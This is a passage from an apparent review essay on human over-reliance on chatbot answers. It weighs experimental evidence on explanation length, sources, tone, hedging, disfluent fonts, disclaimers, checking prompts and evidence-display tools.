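Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. The researchers suggest that people read superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy.

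Shorter answers would therefore seem to remove some of readers' unearned confidence without making them worse at spotting errors, but their effect on what people do is less favourable. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web themselves.

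| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy over both | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Quality of justification, right answers (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Quality of justification, wrong answers (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
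| Wanted to ask a follow-up, right answers | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up, wrong answers | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer. The researchers had picked questions most people get wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible.

Without sources, explanations for wrong answers seemed as well justified as explanations for right ones (5.51 and 5.52). The explanations also made people much less likely to want to ask anything further. But removing the explanations would have lowered overall accuracy, because acceptance fell by 11 points for right answers and by less than 5 for wrong ones. By the earlier condition for yes/no questions, drops of that size help only if the AI is right less than about 29% of the time.

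When sources were present, removing the explanation cut acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points and of right answers by 6.5. Removing it would therefore help users of an AI that is right less than about 57% of the time and harm users of a more accurate one. These thresholds are imprecise, since each percentage comes from 308 answers, but most chatbots people choose for factual questions are probably well above both. Kim and colleagues likewise warn that giving only sources could lower overall accuracy when the AI knows much more than the user.

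The two studies can both be right if explanations make people more confident in an answer whether or not it is accurate, and also persuade them to accept true answers that sound implausible. Cutting explanations would then remove both effects.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Adding sources was more useful than removing explanations. When answers had no explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Both changes improve accuracy, however reliable the AI is.

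Most people got this benefit without much checking, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the answer they were shown was wrong, participants ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. More careful people may click more, so opening sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources in this study were also real and mostly accurate, which a chatbot can't guarantee.

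Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't (p = 0.002).

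The comparison is imperfect because the contradictions arose naturally and on only three questions. It still suggests that contradictions in an explanation can warn readers that the answer may be wrong. Training a model to write more coherent explanations for wrong answers would remove that warning. Kim and colleagues propose software that detects and highlights contradictions. This could help a good deal, since about 70% of people accepted the wrong answer even with the contradiction on the screen.

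### A friendly chatbot and a neutral one

Tone is another part of presentation quality. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. About half got neutral answers. The rest got the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful closing offer of more help. Everyone could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

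People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral (p = 0.030). The estimated odds of agreement were about twice as high, which would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 67% (95% confidence interval 52% to 80%).

The effect of warmth looks more like a general push towards agreement than one specific to wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that it was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost the same size (odds about 1.9 times as high, p = 0.057). Across all answers, warmth had no significant effect on either agreement (p = 0.077) or accuracy (p = 0.225).

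If so, people would accept fewer wrong answers from a neutral chatbot than from a warm one, but also fewer right ones. The added opening and closing also made the warm answers longer, so length may have contributed to the effect. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four counted it against the chatbot, including one who noted that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

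Tone didn't significantly change whether people checked the answers, which depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit such sites, but participants reported their trust after the task, so the task may have influenced it.

People were no more likely to visit these sites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.922). They visited the sites more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that belief also made them reject right answers. Visiting more websites didn't predict higher accuracy. The researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict, which probably made searching less useful than it was in the medical study. The participants may also be atypical, since most people who started the survey left when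 they learned they had to install the extension.

### Selective and uniform doubt

A chatbot that says "I'm not sure" only when its confidence is low gives readers information about that particular answer. Hedging every answer, or always writing in the same plain style, can only change how cautious readers are in general, unless that caution leads them to check the answers.

Suppose a reader is given answers to yes/no questions and can't look anything up, and that a hedge lowers their chance of accepting an answer by the same amount whether it is right or wrong. Hedging a wrong answer then improves the reader's accuracy as much as hedging a right answer reduces it. Hedging therefore raises accuracy overall only if more than half of the hedged answers are wrong.

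Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and hedging an answer lowers acceptance by 20 percentage points. If the chatbot hedges every answer, readers reject 20 more wrong answers and 180 more right ones. If it hedges only 100 answers, 60 of them wrong, readers reject 12 more wrong answers and 8 more right ones. With selective hedging, readers catch fewer errors but judge more answers correctly overall.

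When missed errors do more harm, hedging is worthwhile even if a smaller share of the hedged answers is wrong. If accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, hedging is worthwhile once more than one in ten hedged answers is wrong.

Selective hedging depends on the model being able to separate its right answers from its wrong ones to some degree. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), AUC scores for this ability on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, including those for the models tested by Steyvers and colleagues. The paper illustrates the effect of this limit with a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce the error rate among the answers it still gives to 5%, the model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

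The same figures apply if the model hedges those answers instead of withholding them. Out of 1,000 answers, it would hedge at least 375 right ones and about 230 wrong ones. "I'm not sure" would then appear on about 60% of answers, most of them right. By the rule above, this would lower accuracy for readers who can't check, but it could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Hedging less often would improve these readers' accuracy but leave more errors without a warning.

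Expressions of doubt must also be based on a measurement of the model's confidence. *I'm Not Sure, But…* cites earlier research in which models often expressed confidence or doubt unprompted, but these expressions did not reliably indicate whether the answer was right. Readers could therefore mistake a chatbot's habitual hedging for a warning about a particular answer, even though it gives them almost no information about whether that answer is right.

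### Whether people ignore doubt or resent it

The usual objection to hedging is that people will stop noticing it if it is always there, as they may with fixed notices that AI can make mistakes. The experiments offer only limited evidence on this. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people rated 40 answers whose wording was assigned without regard to accuracy, and on average their confidence still followed the wording closely. So people don't seem to dismiss uninformative doubt right away. But the procedure, as described, didn't tell them which answers were right, so they couldn't learn that the doubt meant nothing.

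People who use a chatbot every day would sometimes find out whether its answers were right. If "I'm not sure" keeps appearing on answers that turn out to be right, they have good reason to discount it, as one participant in the programming study discounted frequent highlights.

There is better evidence that expressing doubt can put people off. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, first-person doubt on half the answers lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Some of that drop was justified, since the system was wrong half the time. But impersonal doubt, used just as often, didn't lower the score (3.36). People may have taken "I'm not sure" as a comment on the system's ability and "It's unclear" as a comment on the state of medical knowledge. If so, the impersonal wording is more pleasant partly because it shifts blame away from the system. There is less evidence that it improves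 accuracy.

Users may resist shorter explanations more than admitted doubt. Kim and colleagues found that when a correct answer had no sources, removing its explanation lowered its rating for justification by nearly three points on a seven-point scale, and 71% of people then wanted to ask a follow-up question. A chatbot could therefore give a short answer first and the explanation on request, although none of these studies tested whether people would ask for it. Some users also like a warm tone, as reactions to changes in ChatGPT's tone have shown.

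## Making text harder to read or visibly rough

A more drastic option is to set the answer in a pale or awkward font, or to make it look like a rough draft. People tend to believe statements that are easy to read, so making an answer harder to read might remove some unearned belief. It might also make people think more carefully, because according to one influential theory, they mistake difficulty in reading a problem for difficulty in the problem itself. If the same were true of chatbot answers, this fix would be very easy to apply, because the designer wouldn't need to know which answers were doubtful.

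### The bat and the ball

The theory's best-known evidence comes from Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre (2007), who gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three arithmetic problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball?

The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then

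*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10

so 2*x* = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

Half the students read the problems in black 12-point type and half in pale grey 10-point italics. Those who read the grey italics solved 2.45 problems on average, compared with 1.90 for the others (p = 0.03).

In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, 13 of them their own, and found that the gain disappeared.

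| | Original, clear font | Original, hard font | All 17 experiments, clear font | All 17 experiments, hard font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 | 3,657 | 3,710 |
| Solved bat and ball | 80% | 75% | 42% | 41% |
| Solved widgets | 20% | 80% | 45% | 46% |
| Solved lily pads | 90% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Average solved (out of 3) | 1.90 | 2.45 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hard font runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. Even the top of that range is less than a tenth of the original gain. One online experiment supplied about 70% of the participants, but the effect was also not significant when each experiment was counted once (p = 0.47).

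The original gain came entirely from the widgets problem. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, though 100 is tempting. Only 4 of the 20 students with the clear font got this right, compared with half of another sample of 300 Princeton students. The clear-font group had probably done unusually badly by chance. If it had matched the larger sample, the original p-value would have been 0.36.

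The data don't support a later proposal by Alter and colleagues that hard fonts help only able people. They reasonably argued that extra thought is no use to someone who can't solve the problem anyway. Meyer and colleagues identified 2,145 people who could solve all three problems once they knew that the tempting answers were wrong. Before that hint, these people had averaged 2.46 correct answers with the clear font and 2.45 with the hard one. The font also made no difference in either medium, paper or screen.

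People took slightly longer with the hard font, about 53 seconds compared with 50. They may have needed the extra time just to make out the words, or spent it finding reasons for their first answer.

People have kept citing the original result despite its failed replications. In *The Study That Just Won't Die*, Collins complains that a *Harvard Business Review* article still presented hard-to-read fonts as an aid to reasoning after he had spent almost ten years objecting to the claim.

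### Catching a false detail

A chatbot user has to notice mistakes in the text, but an arithmetic puzzle's text is correct and the reader makes the mistake. Song and Schwarz ran a closer test in 2008, when they asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two" without noticing that the question should say Noah. People in the experiment caught the error more often when the question was hard to read.

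Meyer and colleagues put the same question to 539 people who were waiting for fireworks in Boston. In a clear font, 69% answered "two", compared with 66% in a hard-to-read font, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). But Song and Schwarz had told their participants to look out for badly formed questions, and Meyer and colleagues hadn't. Hard-to-read fonts might therefore help people who are already looking for errors. Someone who asks a chatbot about train times is probably more like the participants in Boston.

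*Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit* (Tracy, Porot and colleagues, 2023) provides better support for disfluency. The study used computer-generated statements that were grammatical but meaningless, a fair stand-in for polished text without substance. Some statements appeared in Calibri, a plain font, and others in Vladimir Script, which imitates ornate handwriting. Participants rated how profound, meaningful, understandable and believable each statement was, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

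| Experiment | Participants | Text | Average rating, plain font | Average rating, script font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 135 | Meaningless sentences | 4.84 | 4.66 |
| Second | 141 | Meaningless academic paragraphs | 5.11 | 4.92 |
| Third | 250 | Meaningless sentences | 3.65 | 3.48 |
| Fourth | 185 | Meaningless sentences and real inspirational quotes | 4.59 | 4.49 |

The script font lowered ratings significantly in the first three experiments, though only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Some of that drop may reflect legibility, since "understandable" was one of the four ratings.

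The fourth experiment matters most here because it was the only one that included text that deserved a better rating. The font had no significant effect on ratings overall (p = 0.13) or on the gap between ratings of the quotes and the nonsense (p = 0.67), so it didn't improve discrimination, as the term is used for AI answers.

Tracy and colleagues put more weight on a further analysis that included reading time. In the script font, people who spent longer on a meaningless sentence rated it lower, while ratings of real quotes did not vary with reading time. They conclude that disfluency helps people recognise nonsense in particular. However, longer reading was just as strongly associated with lower ratings of nonsense in the plain font. The fonts differed mainly on the real quotes, where longer reading went with somewhat lower ratings only in the plain font. Tracy and colleagues also did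 not control how long people read, so sceptical people may have read more slowly, or strange sentences may have both taken longer to read and received worse ratings.

Difficulty can also push people towards shortcuts. In a doctoral thesis at Bocconi University, Mohsenin found that consumers who had trouble processing product information relied more on the brand, the country of origin or a recommendation. A user given a hard-to-read answer might likewise stop reading the argument and rely on the chatbot's reputation, the opposite of what the designer wanted.

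### A font designed to aid memory

The font Sans Forgetica has slanted letters with gaps that readers have to fill in. It was designed to improve memory, based on the related idea that effort makes people process words more deeply. *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* (2025) lists several studies that found no memory benefit over normal fonts. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues also report no effect in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*.

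Some results are positive. Cui and Liu (2022), in *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font*, found that people recognised words better after studying them in Sans Forgetica than in Arial. According to *Distinctive Sans Forgetica font does not benefit memory accuracy*, other researchers have found benefits only under narrow conditions, such as among strong readers and spellers or when people weren't expecting a test. That paper's own experiments used lists of related words, which often lead people to "remember" a word that wasn't on the list. The font didn't improve correct memories or reduce false ones.

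How well people remember a text is only indirect evidence of how well they spot its errors. A font that did help people remember what they read would also help them remember a chatbot's false claims.

### Why making everything harder is a poor bargain

A literature search found no experiment that put AI answers in a hard-to-read font, gave them a rough layout or removed their formatting, and then counted the errors people caught. Any argument for or against these changes therefore has to be based on these related experiments and on what applying the same change to every answer can do in principle.

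A hard-to-read font on every answer, like a hedge on every answer, would probably make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. People trusted a translation system less after one clumsy passage, and they could likewise come to trust a chatbot less without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. General warnings seem to have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which telling people beforehand that AI can be wrong lowered their overall trust but didn't stop them relying on specific misleading articles.

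A hard-to-read font could still help if it made people check answers, but the evidence shows only that it slows reading. In the third experiment by Tracy and colleagues, people typically spent about 11.3 seconds on a statement in the script font, 14% longer than the 9.9 seconds they spent on one in the plain font. The same slowdown would add about 42 seconds to an answer that normally takes five minutes to read, whether or not the answer contained an error. Readers might make better use of that time by opening a source.

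Some users wouldn't tolerate a hard-to-read font. Meyer and colleagues point out that when researchers approach people in public, the least motivated may walk away on seeing such a font, which would make the people who stay look more careful than they are. A chatbot company testing the font on its own users could make the same mistake, because accuracy among those who kept reading might rise only because careless readers had left.

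Any effect might also wear off, because it depends on readers blaming the difficulty on the content rather than the font. In Mohsenin's research, the shift towards shortcuts vanished when people knew where the difficulty came from. People who used a chatbot with a hard-to-read font every day would soon realise that the font was the cause.

### Roughness that people are meant to notice

Designers can use roughness more openly, as a sign that something is unfinished. Architects often show clients a loose sketch instead of an exact plan so that the clients treat the design as open to change. Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*, asked architects about different kinds of computer drawing and found that they favoured sketch-like images for early drafts. The sketch can be easy to read, as long as the client recognises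 that its style means the design is unfinished.

Charts can also use visible roughness to signal uncertainty. *Evaluating Sketchiness as a Visual Variable for the Depiction of Qualitative Uncertainty* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues, 2012) tested lines that looked hand-drawn and wobbled more when the data were less certain. People found these lines about as intuitive as blur for showing uncertainty, but they preferred dashed lines.

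Readers can't get much precision from visual roughness. In *Sketchy Rendering for Information Visualization*, Wood, Isenberg and colleagues (2012) found that people could order shapes from less to more sketchy, but differed widely in how sketchy they judged each shape to be. A designer could therefore use roughness to mark one passage as more doubtful than another, but not to show that one has a 70% chance of being right and another 85%. The sketchy style also made people worse at comparing the sizes of shapes. But people were more willing to annotate a chart that was clearly sketchy, so users might question AI answers more readily if they looked like drafts.

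Roughness is more useful when it varies with the evidence. If a chatbot used hand-drawn lettering only for its doubtful claims, the lettering would work as uncertainty highlighting, in place of colour. It would also slow readers less than a rough font throughout. If a tenth of the text were in the rough style, the 42 extra seconds in the earlier example would fall to about four.

Like other kinds of highlighting, a rough font can flag correct text and miss errors. It also makes words hardest to read where people need to read most closely. A broken letter or distorted decimal point in a drug dose, for example, could cause a new error. A dashed underline would mark the same passage and leave the words legible.

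### Readers who already find reading hard

Harder-to-read text would take more effort for some people than for others. In *Good Fonts for Dyslexia* (Rello and Baeza-Yates, 2013), 48 people with dyslexia read texts in 12 fonts, and italic styles made their reading worse. The hard-to-read font in the Princeton experiment was italic, small and pale. A font designed to slow a typical reader slightly could stop someone with dyslexia from finishing the answer. If people do believe text less when it is hard to read, readers with dyslexia might also doubt correct answers more than other people do.

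Pale text causes similar trouble for people with low vision. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for websites, call for a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Grey text (colour code #999999) on white has a ratio of about 2.8 to 1. These readers could enlarge the text or override its colours and font, but this could also remove the warning that the designer meant the styling to convey.

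Blind people who use screen readers, which turn text into speech, would usually hear no difference between rough and clean lettering. Rough lettering therefore wouldn't slow them down or warn them about a doubtful claim. A short written label, such as "not confirmed", would reach both them and sighted readers if the screen reader announced it with the claim.

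## Asking users to check before they accept

Designers can ask users to check an answer before accepting it. The mildest way is to put the same disclaimer under every answer. A stronger way is to require users to take a step, such as answering a question, before they can go on. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where people work through checklists or have to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

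### A disclaimer, coloured words and a missing conclusion

Bo and colleagues compared three altered versions of AI advice with the ordinary version, which gave a recommendation and a short explanation. The first added a disclaimer telling people to verify the advice because the AI might not know their full situation. The second coloured low-probability words red and pink. The third, called an "implicit answer", gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion.

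After attention checks, 397 people remained, about 100 for each version. Each answered two hard questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test, and estimated from photographs how many beans were in two jars. The researchers chose tasks that a search engine couldn't solve and asked people not to use outside help. People could earn a small bonus for good answers both before and after they saw the advice.

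The table covers LSAT answers where the person's first choice differed from the AI's. Advice counted as helpful if following it would have corrected a wrong answer. An asterisk marks a significant difference from ordinary advice.

| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed helpful advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed unhelpful advice (overreliance) | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
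| Ratio of the two rates | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting cut overreliance by 18 points, and the implicit answer cut it by 19. People also followed helpful advice less often, by 14 points with highlighting and 8 with the implicit answer, though either of these two drops could be due to chance. If all these estimates are accurate, highlighting would lead to more good decisions about whether to follow the AI only if less than 56% of the advice people disagreed with was helpful. For the implicit answer, the limit would be 70%. The disclaimer has no such limit, because it reduced overreliance and people followed helpful advice more often.

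The disclaimer was therefore the only design that significantly improved discrimination, but the evidence for this is weak. The result had a p-value of 0.04 and was the only one of the 12 comparisons on this ratio to pass the 5% threshold (each design had one comparison on the LSAT and three on the beans). The p-values also seem to be one-sided, since the paper gives p = 0.5 for two groups with the same rate. A two-sided test would roughly double the disclaimer's p-value to 0.08, which misses the threshold. The drops in overreliance with highlighting and the implicit answer would still be significant.

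None of the designs significantly changed final accuracy. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right on their own and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either their own answer or the advice was correct. With about 200 answers per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of several points. Some overreliance also had no effect on accuracy, because people swapped one wrong option for another.

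On the bean task, people could move part of the way towards the AI's number. Bo and colleagues measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has moved halfway to the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. If only weights above 0.5 count as following the advice, people followed ordinary advice 80% of the time when it was helpful and 61% when it wasn't. With the implicit answer, people had to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves to learn what the AI recommended, and many apparently skipped it or got a different number. Both rates were 45%, so people followed the AI less overall and were no more likely to follow helpful advice than unhelpful advice.

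Neither the disclaimer nor highlighting significantly improved discrimination in the bean task at any of the three cut-offs. Highlighting also made people less likely to adopt helpful advice in full (30%, down from 47%; p = 0.02).

The designs also had mixed effects on confidence. Among people who followed the AI's LSAT advice, only those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.04). With highlighting, people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones (p = 0.03). In the bean task, only the implicit answer made confidence rise more after right decisions than after wrong ones.

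The disclaimer was the same under every answer, so it isn't obvious how it could help people tell good advice from bad. They couldn't check the advice against outside sources, but on the LSAT they could reread the passage, which contained everything they needed. The disclaimer may have had less effect in the jar task because most of the beans were hidden, so looking again didn't help. But people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the control group did, so if it made them think again, they must have done so quickly.

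### Questions about the AI's plan

A checking step can also direct people to a particular part of the work. Many AI tools now show a plan, a list of proposed steps, along with the result. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan helped people notice when it was flawed.

In their experiment, 214 people reviewed AI work on five writing tasks, such as analysing app reviews and tidying city-council minutes. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each task. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps), and the drafts followed the faulty plans. People rated how ready the work was, completed their checking step, rated the work again and wrote feedback.

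The checking step depended on the group:

- 45 people chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it included that step. They could pick from a list or write their own answer.
- 50 people picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 people answered the assumption questions and then the what-if questions.
- 60 people just clicked "Proceed".

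The questions had no wrong answers because they were meant to make people think about the plan. The researchers then used the written feedback to judge whether each person had accepted flawed work or rejected sound work.

Overreliance was lowest after the assumption questions and highest after the what-if questions (p = 0.008). Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, was 0.19. The paper shows the rates only in a chart, but the test result implies a gap of about 19 percentage points if the two groups together accepted half of the flawed work, or about 15 points if they accepted a fifth.

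Underreliance was also lowest after the assumption questions and highest in the group that just clicked "Proceed", but none of these differences was significant. People seem to have become better at telling correct work from incorrect work, rather than more cautious in general. Overall, they judged the work correctly about 12 points more often after assumption questions than after what-if questions (p = 0.04).

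However, the group with no questions didn't differ significantly from any other group in overreliance. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that assumption questions work better than what-if questions, but it doesn't show that asking them is better than asking nothing. That second comparison matters most to a company deciding whether to add a checking step.

The paper's main tests treat each person's three judgments as if they came from three different people, which can make p-values too small. A statistical model in the appendix corrects for this, but its results are the opposite of those from the main tests. It estimates accuracy at 33% with assumption questions, 42% with both kinds, 52% with none and 58% with what-if questions.

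The model's figures are most likely the rates of wrong judgments. The model also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the main results show them doing worse, and reversing the coding would resolve both contradictions. Accuracy would then be 67% with assumption questions and 48% with none, a large improvement. But the appendix gives two incompatible p-values for that comparison, 0.002 and 0.33, so the improvement remains uncertain.

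Interviews with 12 other people suggest why assumption questions might help. One interviewee had skimmed the draft about the app and didn't know how to start checking it. After reading the assumption question, this person went back to a step in the plan that seemed to rely on information missing from the source document. A what-if question may be less useful because someone can describe what would happen if a step failed without noticing that the step is already wrong.

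The questions added little work, as ratings of how demanding the writing tasks were didn't differ significantly between groups (p = 0.39). People found the assumption questions less mentally demanding than the assumption and what-if questions together (p = 0.01), but not significantly less demanding than the what-if questions alone.

People rated the assumption questions and what-if questions together as the most helpful, though answering both didn't significantly reduce overreliance. According to the abstract, people found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumption questions, but that difference wasn't significant. In the interviews, six people preferred the assumption questions and four the what-if questions.

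Ghosh and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which the steps that best reduced overreliance often felt frustrating or cumbersome to people. If assumption questions do reduce overreliance, they may do so with less frustration.

### When checking is worth the effort

A required question stops people from skipping the checking step, but they can still answer it without much thought. Whether they put in the effort probably depends on what they expect to gain. Bo and colleagues explain the results of the implicit answer this way, citing earlier research in which people ignored explanations that took more effort than the task.

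Checking an answer pays off when

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a chatbot tells someone when a shop closes, and a wrong answer would mean a wasted 30-minute trip. Checking takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the chance of an error is 5%, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes on average, which is less than the 3 minutes it takes, so it isn't worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 12.5%, or if the check takes less than 1.2 minutes. For a drug dose, the possible harm is so great that a slow check is worthwhile even when an error is unlikely.

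Users have to estimate the chance of an error, and a polished answer can lead them to estimate it too low. If the real chance in the shop example is 15%, the check saves 3.6 minutes on average, more than the 3 minutes it takes. A user who thinks the chance is only 5% because the answer reads well will skip it. Different estimates of this chance may help explain why some people in the study of warm and neutral chatbots looked up every answer and others looked up none.

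The harm may also fall on someone else. A person who summarises a report for a colleague has to do the checking, but the colleague may suffer if the summary is wrong. Participants in experiments have even less to lose because nobody acts on their answers, so they may check less than they would at work, although knowing that researchers are watching could make them check more.

A designer can change this calculation by warning users that an error is likely, as highlighting does, or by making the check quicker.

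### Evidence beside each claim

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to make it quicker to check a chatbot's answers against research papers. The tool splits an answer into claims. When the user clicks on one, the tool highlights the matching claim from the papers, with the evidence for it. Relevant claims from the papers appear on teal cards if the answer includes them and on red cards if it leaves them out. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

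Twenty-six NASA researchers used this tool for one task and a simpler version for another. The simpler version linked sentences in the answer to the source text, much as many commercial chatbots do. In each task, participants had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word AI draft about four papers on Mars exploration. They could also ask a chatbot about the papers.

| | Source links | Claim-by-claim evidence | p-value |
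|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (1 = draft left unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks on evidence and sources | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 |

Trust fell by about half a point (*d* = 0.44), but people didn't edit the draft more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust alone isn't enough to change what people do. That is a reasonable argument against using trust to measure success, but the study can't show whether people used the evidence well.

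The reliance score falls as participants change more words in the draft, whether they are correcting a false claim or rewording a true one. Someone who checks a claim and finds it right should leave it alone, so a useful check may produce no edit. To find out whether the evidence helped, researchers would need to plant errors in the draft and count how many people corrected them.

Checking with the tool also wasn't as quick or easy as intended. Answers to participants' own questions took about 90 seconds on average, so 13 of them would have taken nearly all of the 20 minutes. Answers to ready-made questions appeared without that delay. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered.

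The results may understate the problem of delay. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, including some who said the slow responses had kept them from engaging with the information.

With source links, people who trusted the AI more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57). With claim-by-claim evidence, the correlation was close to zero (0.06). People may have based their edits on the evidence rather than on their general opinion of the AI. But correlations from 26 people are imprecise, and time pressure could also explain the weaker correlation, since people who run out of time may edit little whether or not they trust the AI.

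Separate claims are useful only if the software finds the right ones. When the researchers compared its output with existing collections of scientific claims, it recovered 62% of the claims in one and 88% in another. The red cards also need careful reading because they show what an answer has left out, and a short answer about four papers has to leave out a great deal. In the medical study, people who saw the argument diagram searched the web less. A detailed display of evidence could also make people feel that someone has already done the checking.

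### A ranked list of doubts

Users may not have time to check everything that looks doubtful in a long answer. Before building a tool for this problem, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026, *U-Lens*) asked 12 daily users of language models to mark whatever they doubted in long answers and explain their thinking as they read.

The effort of checking clearly affected what these readers planned to do. They would look up a name or a date because that was quick, but they would ask the model to explain a vague statement. If a whole passage seemed doubtful, they rarely wanted to verify each claim, and preferred to ask for a new version, compare the passage with another model's answer, or drop it. They were content to leave a doubt unresolved if it didn't affect their understanding of the rest.

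The tool that Mei and colleagues built lists doubtful passages, with the most doubtful at the top. Users can set how doubtful a passage must be to appear. Clicking on a passage opens a card that explains the problem and suggests what to do, such as searching for a source or asking the model to clarify, with an estimate of the effort involved. The tool also lists places where an answer seems to contradict itself.

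For most passages, the score is

doubt = 1 − estimated probability that the passage is supported

A statistical model makes the estimate from signals recorded while the language model writes, including some related to generation probability. Mei and colleagues trained the statistical model on 7,059 passages that another AI model had labelled with the help of web searches.

In the test, 18 people aged 18 to 26 prepared AI answers for a teammate, with a limited number of checks for each answer. They used the full tool for some answers and, for others, a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. With the full tool, people verified answers more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload.

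Both displays used the same statistical model, so the improvement probably came mostly from how the tool organised the doubts. The study can't show which feature mattered, because the full tool also marked smaller passages, flagged contradictions, explained its concerns and suggested actions. It also doesn't show whether people would check answers if nobody had asked them to. Mei and colleagues left out answers that were nearly flawless, so checking was more likely to turn up errors than it would be with a very accurate chatbot.

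The ranking also doesn't account for how much harm an error would do. It orders most passages by the estimated chance that they are wrong, so a birthplace with a doubt score of 0.6 would appear above a drug dose with a score of 0.2. But if a wrong dose would do 100 times as much harm as a wrong birthplace, the expected harm would be about 33 times greater for the dose, so it should come first. Users may notice this, but someone with only a few minutes might start at the top of the list.

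### When prompts become routine

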